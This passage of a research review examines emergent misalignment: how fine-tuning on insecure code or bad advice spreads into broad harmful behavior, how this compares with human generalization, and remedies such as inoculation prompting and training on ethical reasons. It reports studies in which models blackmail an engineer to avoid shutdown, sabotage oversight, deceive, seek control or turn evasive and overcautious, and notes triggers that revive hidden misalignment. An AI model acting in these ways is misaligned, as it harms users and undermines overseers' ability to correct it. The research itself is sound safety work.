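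If so, the model does generalize through a concept people would recognize, but the concept is "a bad character" rather than "insecure code". The way the effect reverses fits this account. Wang and colleagues retrained the misaligned model on a little over 100 examples of secure code, and its broadly harmful behavior almost vanished. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the original lesson had been about code. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it partly kept the narrow skill after the broad behavior had mostly gone.

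Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a single evil persona. In one Olmo model, they extracted the directions in the activations that separate misaligned answers from the rest. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

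They argue that the harm depends on how close a test prompt is to the training data. For 822 prompts from real users, they measured how far the model's representation of each prompt was, before fine-tuning, from its average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts led to more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, though they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent relation with distance. For the three advice datasets, however, closer prompts were also more open-ended, and an open-ended question leaves more room for a harmful answer.

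Zhang and colleagues also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the model's answers would be afterward. In two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, these predictions accounted for roughly 20–50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. Activations from the version before any assistant training worked about as well as those from the assistant, so some of what determines where a lesson will spread is already present after pretraining.

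The two accounts are partly compatible. A toxic persona could be one of several features that fine-tuning strengthens, and a prompt's distance from the training data could determine how strongly the prompt activates it. Neither group tested whether larger models represent test prompts as closer to the training data, which would directly explain a trend with size. Vetter and colleagues found features that can cause or suppress misalignment in all four of their smaller models, so such features aren't unique to very large ones.

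### What a correlation with size shows

Insecure Python code shares hardly any words with a sentence about betrayal. If fine-tuning on the code changes how larger models complete that sentence but not how smaller models do, the lesson depends less on surface similarity in the larger models. To that extent, Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation supports the claim that larger models apply a narrow harmful lesson more widely.

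But it could equally count as a failure of boundary. If the concept is "hide security flaws in code", all 240 sentences lie outside it, and the larger models are applying the lesson where it doesn't belong. The same scores would show reach if the concept were "harm people", which does cover the sentences. The test can't distinguish between these two readings or show whether people would have predicted the spread.

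The teaching control would be a better test of the concept's boundary, because it contains insecure code without the harmful purpose. If larger models apply the concept more as a person would, the difference in harm between training on ordinary insecure code and training on insecure code for teaching should grow with model size. If larger models only spread lessons more widely, training on insecure code for teaching should also cause more harm in them. Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure code only with secure code, and the other comparisons by size used good advice or other harmless replies as controls, so we can't use these comparisons to distinguish the two possibilities.

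## Does the lesson stop where a person would expect it to stop?

To judge whether the effects of training on insecure code have spread too far, we need some idea of where a person would have expected them to stop. Psychologists have measured how people extend concepts to new cases since the 1970s, though they have mostly studied categories such as birds and furniture, not harmful advice. Their results help make two of the tests for human-like concept use more precise: whether a trained behavior weakens in less typical cases, and whether it matches what people predict.

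### Robins, sparrows and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. In ratings Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, people judged an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a poor one. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that membership itself is a matter of degree. A dress is typical clothing, for instance, and a Band-Aid is much less typical.

Typicality also affects what people infer. In a property induction task, people read that one kind of thing has an unfamiliar property and judge whether another kind has it too. Researchers often leave the property blank, as in "robins have property P", so that people can't answer from memory. People extend a property of robins to sparrows more readily than to geese or penguins. They are also more willing to conclude that all birds have a property if they learn that robins have it than if they learn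 that penguins do.

In 1990, Osherson and colleagues explained these judgments with the similarity-coverage model. For a single premise p and conclusion c, it gives

strength = a · sim(p, c) + (1 − a) · coverage(p)

Here sim is the similarity between the two, from 0 to 1, and a is a weight. Coverage is the premise's average similarity to the members of the smallest category that contains both premise and conclusion. In a hypothetical world with only four birds, the similarities might be:

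| Premise | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Penguin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.675 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

With a = 0.5, the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.675, or about 0.79, while the argument from robins to penguins has a strength of only 0.49. When the conclusion is about all birds, both terms equal the coverage, so the strength is 0.68 if the premise is about robins and 0.55 if it is about penguins.

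These numbers also contain a mistake. The argument from robins to all birds scores higher (0.68) than the one from robins to penguins (0.49), although penguins must have any property that all birds have. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the inclusion fallacy, so generalizing as people do is not always correct.

In the example of admitting mistakes, a plain bug is a typical mistake, like the robin, and recommending a library that its maintainers later drop is an atypical one, like the penguin. If fine-tuned models generalize as people do, training a model only on such recommendations should teach it less about mistakes in general than training it on plain bugs.

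### Models on the same questions

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compares people and two OpenAI models on the same choices between a stronger and a weaker argument. The researchers wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and analyzed answers from 110 people. The table shows in how many of these three domains each group significantly preferred the argument that the theory predicts.

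| Stronger argument | Weaker argument | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bluejay, so sparrow | Robin and bluejay, so goose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Robin, so all birds | Penguin, so all birds | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bluejay and falcon, so all birds | Bluejay and falcon, so all animals | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Crow and peacock, so all birds | Crow, peacock and rabbit, so all birds | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fly, so bee | Fly and orangutan, so bee | 2 | 0 | 0 |

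GPT-4 followed the human pattern for similarity and typicality, and GPT-3.5 didn't. But the test conditions favored GPT-4, whose prompt was the best of several and asked for written reasoning before the answer. GPT-3.5 had a plainer prompt, and its answers depended strongly on the order of the two arguments. When Han and colleagues balanced the order in earlier work, GPT-3.5 did show both effects. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from being less sensitive to format.

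In the last row, GPT-4 significantly preferred the opposite argument in all three domains. A person who learns that flies have a property may suspect that it is specific to insects. Learning that orangutans also have it suggests otherwise, so the person has less reason to expect it in bees. GPT-4 often reasoned that an extra example should strengthen a conclusion, without accounting for how the new example changed which category the examples suggested. Someone choosing fine-tuning examples to convey a concept would want the model to account for that change.

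Han and colleagues studied answers to prompts, while Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied internal representations in over 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They then used an algorithm to group each model's vectors for these items and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (a perfect match).

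All the models scored above chance, averaging about 0.55 in their best layers. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that encodes text rather than generating it, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models 100 times its size.

The typicality test measured the similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models, whatever their size. The correlations were even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

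Shani and colleagues interpret this as a difference in priorities, with models compressing categories and people keeping more of their inner detail. They score a grouping by adding two costs:

cost = bits needed to tell the groups apart + β × average squared distance from the group's center

Eight items in two groups of four need one bit, while eight groups of one need three bits but have no distance penalty. With β = 1, groups from the models' vectors always had a lower total penalty than the human categories. But this result is partly built into the method, because the sorting algorithm chooses groups that keep the distance penalty low.

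The typicality result is more relevant here. If fine-tuning acts on representations in which robins are hardly more birdlike than penguins, a trained behavior might apply almost evenly across a category instead of weakening for less typical members. But a model could also store typicality in ways other than the similarity between two vectors. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models assigned a higher probability to the example that people think of most readily, using pairs of Italian sentences such as "a robin is a type of bird". The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was right up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

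Neither result involves fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict 10.7 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, 0.6 to 1 billion parameters were enough to match a 70-billion-parameter baseline. For experiments with an unfamiliar structure, the larger models were clearly better. Hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, so the models relied on more than patterns in people's earlier choices.

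This is good evidence that larger models apply the lesson more widely. It comes from one training set and several model families. It doesn't test whether the lesson stops where it should, because predicting human choices was the right thing to do in every test. A larger model may also have learned more about psychology experiments in pretraining, including ones that resemble the unfamiliar tasks.

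### What people expect after seeing one answer

Comparing a model's generalization with people's expectations requires measuring those expectations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured people's expectations about what language models can answer correctly. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these revisions the human generalization function.

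For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers selected pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tasks and trained a version of BERT to predict when people revise. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People doubt a model on hard questions after it misses an easy one, but they infer little about hard questions when it gets an easy one right.

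A more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with easier ones and get wrong answers. People can tell which problems the first model can't solve.

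To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each pair of questions by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is a person's estimated belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

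| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

At the 50% threshold, larger models fit people's expectations better, but at the 99% threshold, smaller models do. The three Llama 2 models show both trends within one family. In one reported failure, the 70-billion-parameter version correctly explained what Hume thought morality rests on, then failed to pick out the clearly wrong act when choosing between a stabbing and taking away a child's games.

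The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong. The scores imply that people's confidence on those questions averages a little over 60% for every model in the table, from Alpaca to GPT-4. So people are overconfident about all the models, and only slightly more so about the larger ones. The figures for people's beliefs are also BERT's estimates rather than direct measurements, and the models are several generations old.

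The study is about what models can do, so it can't show whether fine-tuning generalizes as people expect. But it shows that a larger model can match people better on average and worse when mistakes have serious consequences. A study of fine-tuning could miss this pattern if it reported only average agreement.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey on fine-tuned models, but Betley, Tan and colleagues did a rougher check for their insecure-code experiment. Before publishing, they described the experiment to researchers who hadn't heard of it and asked what would happen. Owain Evans, one of the team, told 80,000 Hours that people in this "little survey" didn't expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post about the reaction, quotes his reply to a reader who found it obvious that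 a model trained to undermine users in one area would do so in others.

Asking in advance matters because people can easily explain a result like this once they know it. The spread did not match what informed people predicted. The survey is still weak evidence about human concepts, because the researchers were predicting what GPT-4o would do, and their answers reflect theories about fine-tuning as well as ideas about bad character. Ordinary people could answer quite differently if asked what else they would expect from a programmer who hides security flaws.

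Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training produces the broad version of the lesson when a narrow one would fit the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, judged by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the examples well, and stable if disturbing that change slightly does little damage. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post that also summarizes this work, adds that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data.

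A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning can change a model in two ways. Change g makes its advice worse on every subject, and change m restores good advice on every subject except medicine. Then

harm in medicine = g

harm elsewhere = g − m

If the training set contains only bad medical advice, the loss depends on g alone. The model can fit the data with g = 1 and m = 0, a change of length 1. Being harmful only in medicine requires g = 1 and m = 1, a change of length about 1.41 if the two changes are at right angles. The longer change fits the data no better, so training doesn't push the model toward it.

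Evans (2025) gave a similar explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk at an event run by the research group FAR.AI. Training rewards malicious behavior in one domain, and nothing offsets this by rewarding good behavior elsewhere. People seldom learn this way. Someone who starts cutting corners at work still has friends and family who object to being lied to. If people are better than models at confining what they learn to one domain, this may be partly because other people keep correcting them in the rest of their lives.

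The example assumes that a model has a single direction for harmful behavior, which Li and colleagues dispute. But it fits what happened when Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule and failed. The small differences between their runs shrank further as they tested the models on more questions.

How well a model knows a task beforehand may also affect how far the harm spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model on good responses to six synthetic tasks, each in five domains, and then on bad responses in a single domain. The bad behavior spread much further to the other domains in tasks the model had learned well, perhaps because its behavior in poorly learned tasks was tied more closely to each domain. Six tasks is a small sample. If the pattern holds, though, bad lessons should spread further in larger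 models simply because those models are better at most tasks, and this would happen through the same shared knowledge that helps useful training generalize.

### Is the spread itself human-like?

One reply is that people also generalize broadly when they judge character. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) summarizes moral psychology research showing that people infer motives from actions and character from motives. They may judge someone harshly for wanting to hurt others even if no harm results, and excuse a violent act they see as self-defense. The insecure-code experiments fit this pattern fairly well, since training on the same flawed code did not make models broadly harmful when the user had asked for the code for teaching.

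*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models with emergent misalignment have acquired a disposition rather than a collection of separate errors, because the changes are coherent and leave general abilities intact. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people and compared them with fine-tuned models. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items changed the models' behavior on other measures in ways that closely resembled the profiles of antisocial people.

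The resemblance is striking, but personality questionnaires are about general attitudes, so these items were broader than Python code. Also, the human data show which traits occur together across people, not that someone who picks up one bad habit will develop the others.

The second reply is that people keep domains apart far better than this. A person who pads an expense report doesn't usually begin to call for human extinction. Vafa and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support, since people rarely changed their expectations after seeing an answer to an unrelated question. But people may well generalize more widely from someone's honesty than from their knowledge of chemistry. Testing this reply would require measuring how far dishonesty in one part of a person's life carries over to the rest, and none of these studies does that.

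The two replies partly address different questions. The first is about what observers infer from a bad act, and the second is about what people who commit one go on to do. Both could be true if observers overestimate how consistent people are. A language model learns from text in which people describe one another, including much fiction with consistent villains. It might therefore learn the observers' view of character and, after fine-tuning, act the way readers expect a villain to act rather than the way a careless programmer would.

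The harm that spreads has some structure that a person would recognize. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model that learned to exploit scoring flaws in real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Most people would probably expect a cheat to lie as well. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the same group found that training on insecure code led models toward seeking control and violating privacy, while training on wrong advice led them toward directly harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues' own benchmark shows that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers can differ greatly in which harmful behaviors they show, so the overall rate alone may not show whether a lesson stayed close to its theme.

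Other results are hard to fit to any human idea of character. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. A person would be unlikely to become worse by studying well-regarded chemistry answers. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned, so Zhang and colleagues' result may partly reflect damage to the model. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data get more harmful answers, which resembles how people generalize less from sparrows to penguins than to more similar birds. But in their experiments, a few stray tokens could also drastically change how harmful an answer was.

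On balance, a fine-tuned model seems to extend a lesson along the same theme a person would, but how far the lesson spreads and how much trivial details affect that spread seem unlike a person. This judgment is tentative because it compares measurements of models with guesses about people.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would measure models, observers and people's own conduct on the same set of domains. For the models, it could use the design in the post *Training model to predict its own generalization*, which defines 100 areas of advice, such as careers, education and finance. A model is fine-tuned on bad advice in one area, and a judge scores its answers in the others from 0 to 100 for "evilness". To study the effect of size, researchers could repeat this with models of different sizes from one family, stopping each at the same training loss. A second training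 set, in which users ask for bad advice as teaching material, would serve as a control.

The method of Vafa and colleagues needs little change to measure what observers expect. People would estimate how often an adviser gives harmful answers in each area, read some of the bad medical advice, and estimate again. The increase in their estimate for each area would measure how much they expect the harmful behavior to spread there.

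People's own conduct is harder to measure. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, which could help analyze data on conduct. But a correlation between tasks wouldn't show that dishonesty had spread from one to the other, because some people may have been dishonest in both from the start. Researchers would need to assign people at random, paying some to steer clients toward poor products and others to advise them honestly, then give both groups new tasks without that incentive. For ethical reasons the harm would have to be mild, so the experiment couldn't cover the most extreme answers that models give.

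The table shows hypothetical percentage-point increases in harmful answers after a lesson in bad medical advice. The last two columns give each model's root-mean-square distance from the two human rows.

| | Diet advice | Tax advice | A wish for the world | Proofreading | Distance from expectations | Distance from conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers expect | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | | |
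| People's own conduct | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 55 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 4.3 | 23.8 |
| Model B | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25.6 | 2.5 |
| Model C | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

Models A and C have the same average increase, but only A follows a human pattern. In this example, the second reply is right about how people behave, and model A has learned how people think a bad adviser behaves. If people's own conduct spread as widely as observers expect, the first reply would be completely right. Model C would be evidence against calling the spread human-like in either sense.

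If larger models apply a lesson more like people do, at least one of the two distances should shrink as model size increases. If the average increase grew while neither distance shrank, larger models would only be applying the lesson more widely.

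## Does training for good behavior generalize better in larger models?

Alignment training depends on the same kind of spread as emergent misalignment, but with good lessons. Developers can't write an example for every situation, so they hope that a model trained to be honest in some conversations will be honest in others. An optimistic argument holds that this should work better in larger models:

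1. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty. There is fairly good evidence that models have concepts of this kind. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found features in GPT-4o that were linked to morally questionable characters and could change its answers on many subjects.
2. Larger models represent such concepts more abstractly. The evidence here is partial. Grosse and colleagues found that English texts influenced Korean and Turkish queries more in larger models, but they studied pretraining, and neither query was about honesty.
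3. A few good examples are therefore enough to select the right concept. Small training sets can clearly strengthen a broad concept, but with insecure code it was one that nobody had intended.
4. The model then applies that concept in new situations, and only where it belongs. Few studies of alignment training test this at more than one model size.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that if a model has a concept, training will strengthen it. A set of polite refusals fits both "avoid causing harm" and "refuse whatever sounds alarming". A larger model probably represents both ideas better, so size alone doesn't determine which one training will strengthen.

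### One principle in place of many rules

An early study gave the argument some support. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether the single idea of doing what is best for humanity could replace a list of rules against specific faults. They used constitutional AI, a method in which a language model takes over the job of human raters and judges answers by written principles:

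1. A model writes questions meant to bring out a fault, such as a stated desire for power.
2. An assistant with 6.4 billion parameters writes two answers to each question.
3. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters reads one of the principles and chooses the better answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune another model on these choices, so that it can give any answer a score. This is the preference model, and its scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

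The specific version had four principles against each of five faults in a model: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. The general version had nine phrasings of the humanity principle, one of which is based on what someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

The preference model is trained only on which answer won, without being given the principles, so it has to learn the idea behind the choices from the choices themselves. Kundu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on the same choices, so the experiment comes close to testing whether larger models are better at learning a general idea from examples. It can't show that a few examples are enough, because the general version used 97,706 questions.

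The test had nine sets of about 1,000 questions. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one. The score was how often the preference model rated the harmless answer higher, and guessing would give about 50%.

| Size of the preference model | Specific principles | General principle |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 13 and 22 billion | No steady improvement with size | Not effective |
| 52 billion | Reasonable on survival, power and risk, weaker on the rest | Not effective |
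| 175 billion | Much better on average | Nearly as good on some faults, but just under 60% on identity |

Both versions improved sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. But when an assistant with 175 billion parameters wrote the candidate answers, there was no clear jump, and no preference model did especially well. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the smaller assistant's answers were more varied. A larger model may therefore need varied examples to benefit from its size.

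Size also mattered less for ordinary harmfulness. Even the smaller general-principle models learned to recognize answers that crowdworkers considered harmful, although they did poorly on most of the nine sets. Some of those sets concern subtle ideas, such as a desire to keep one's options open, and a small model may fail on them because it doesn't understand the question. The largest general-principle model beat even a preference model trained on human feedback about harmlessness. With the specific principles, larger models were better at spotting the listed faults but worse at judging ordinary harmfulness, so size did not make up for a narrow list of rules.

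Kundu and colleagues then used the preference models to train assistants, all with 175 billion parameters. The assistant trained only on the general principle expressed much less interest in power and survival, but it became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. In a typical answer to a question about protecting something essential to its survival, it declined to advise and recommended human experts. At the largest size in the study, the training therefore generalized widely, but it also made the assistant withhold help it should have given. Adding comparisons that rewarded helpfulness prevented the evasiveness.

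These results come from models that are three years old and far weaker than current ones, so there is little reason to expect a threshold at the same model size today.

### Training on reasons

More recent work at Anthropic varies the content of the training examples instead of the size of the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets. They measured how often it chose the unethical option in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

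| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with the right action and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI behaves well in every example. The difference is that the replies behind the third row more often discuss why the unethical option would be wrong, while those behind the second tend to get on with the task. (These are explanations that the user can read. Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning before each answer.)

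The advice data is the better test of abstraction. It trains the model only to talk about a person's dilemma, while in the test the model faces a dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools. Although the two formats have little in common, the advice data worked as well as about 28 times as much data modeled on the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved that score much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike the training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

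The benefit came mainly from the quality of the replies rather than the topic of the advice. Near the end of data generation, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the model took the unethical option 19% of the time, even though the questions were still about ethical dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither set of texts was about blackmail or resembled the test scenarios, but training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Haiku model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

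Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Much of the pretraining text about AI characters is science fiction in which they behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. It also suggests that the model's good behavior depended partly on the name. A person would presumably keep their values under an alias.

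The format of the training data also mattered. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added descriptions of software tools to its safety training and made the instructions more varied. The tasks never required the tools, but the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, where an agent does use tools. If the model had already learned to avoid harm regardless of format, adding unused tools should have made little difference.

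These experiments suggest that training examples can pick out a general concept of good conduct, provided they make the concept explicit. They don't show that larger models generalize better from such examples. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Sonnet and Haiku models and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on scale. Opus 4.5 did well, but Anthropic had also changed its training data by then. The scenario scores also measure only how far the trained behavior spreads, because a model that avoided every drastic action, including justified ones, would score just as well.

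### Which values spread together

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers more values and two size classes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each one. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

They measured transfer from one value to another as the share of the remaining gap that training closes, much as Domingues and colleagues measured changes in harmful behavior. If training lowers the score for the second value, the transfer is negative, and its size is the drop divided by the original score. For example, if training on honesty lowers a model's humility score from 0.6 to 0.45, the transfer is −0.25.

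Liu and colleagues tried to predict these transfers before training. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual transfer between them, which suggests that values don't spread mainly according to their meaning as people describe it. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activations when it acted on each value, reached 0.45.

This is a problem for a developer who chooses values by discussing what they mean. For instance, the study cites earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. But the 0.05 is weaker evidence that models generalize in an inhuman way, because automatically measuring the similarity of two short texts is a crude substitute for human judgment. When Liu and colleagues applied the same measure to examples of behavior instead of descriptions, its predictions improved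 considerably. People might also predict better if they saw the training examples and not just the name of the value.

The models came from two families, each with a smaller and a larger version. For each model, Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity between its internal representations of every pair of values. The table shows how well these similarities agreed between the two sizes. The first column of results is for models trained on pairs of better and worse replies, and the second is for models trained on good replies alone.

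| Models compared | Pairs of replies | Good replies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 30 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The two sizes therefore arrange the values in much the same way, with no sign that models of around 30 billion parameters arrange them in a more human way than models a quarter of their size. The sizes could still differ in abstraction, because two models could agree on which values are alike while one ties each value more closely to particular wording.

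### Safety training in other languages

Translating the requests is a stricter test because the translations share few words with the originals. If a model learned in English to refuse requests because of the harm they would do, it should also refuse them in Swahili.

In practice, safety behavior learned in widely used languages tends to degrade in languages with little training text, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Several of the studies it covers identify pretraining as the main bottleneck, and one found that alignment methods mostly improve safety in languages already well represented in the pretraining data. This fits the first step of the optimistic argument, since fine-tuning can't select a concept that pretraining never connected to the language of the request.

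*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, within one language, models' internal representations of a harmful request were very similar whether the request was translated literally or adapted to the local culture. Both representations were only weakly connected to those associated with safety in English. The models could apparently relate the two versions to each other without linking either to what they had learned about harm in English. The evidence is correlational, so the weak connection may not be what causes unsafe replies.

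Other experiments intervened in the model directly and found some structure shared across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified sparse pathways through the network that support refusals. Languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages were safer to begin with, and they lost more safety when the researchers masked the pathways. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracted a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in one language and wrote it into the model's weights. A direction from English prompts made every model tested refuse more harmful requests in Arabic, and directions from Arabic prompts also increased refusals in English. The size of the effect varied between models.

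So a concept of harm can carry over between languages, but unevenly, and more pretraining text seems to help. As with the Korean and Turkish queries, the effect of size is hard to isolate because larger models can usually handle more languages. A fair comparison would include only requests that each model can translate correctly. It would also need harmless requests that sound alarming, because without them a model that refused everything in Arabic would appear perfectly safe.

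### Inoculation prompting

Developers may be able to limit the unwanted spread of a trained behavior by changing how the training examples explain it. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the examples asking for the unwanted behavior, then remove that instruction when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works for the same reason as the teaching control, in which users ask for insecure code for a class: the prompt makes the bad reply less surprising, so training changes the model less.

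This follows from how the loss is calculated. If the model gives the next training token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and training raises that token's score with a push proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a malicious reply begins with a token that has a probability of 1% after an ordinary prompt and 90% after an instruction to be malicious. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The same principle applies in real training, which sums such effects over many tokens and weights.

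Kutasov and colleagues applied this in reverse by preceding well-behaved training replies with an instruction to be ruthless, which makes the replies more surprising. Training with the instruction reduced misalignment more than training without it.

The method can be selective, as a simple experiment shows. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how the model answered other questions when prompted only to be a helpful and concise assistant.

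| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

No training example was in English capitals or in ordinary Spanish. The model learned whichever habit the instruction didn't cover. But the result isn't fully stable. Without the request to be concise, the rate of English capitals was only 35%.

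Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They told GPT-4.1 during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and this almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code. The same instruction also greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Without inoculation, both were less misaligned than GPT-4.1, so these results can't show whether the method works better in larger models.

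The instruction's meaning matters. An instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention language.

Wording also matters, sometimes more than meaning. Calling the assistant "malicious" worked much better than calling it "evil". In another test, models picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by another model that loved owls. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned something specific to the word "owl".

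### Cues that bring the behavior back

An inoculated model still learns the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues could easily draw out broad misalignment by telling the model it was evil. Telling the model that it writes secure code also had some effect, which is harder to explain because that prompt asks for the opposite of the bad behavior.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar hidden effects with other remedies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions about unrelated subjects. With no special prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python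 template. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations left a similar weakness.

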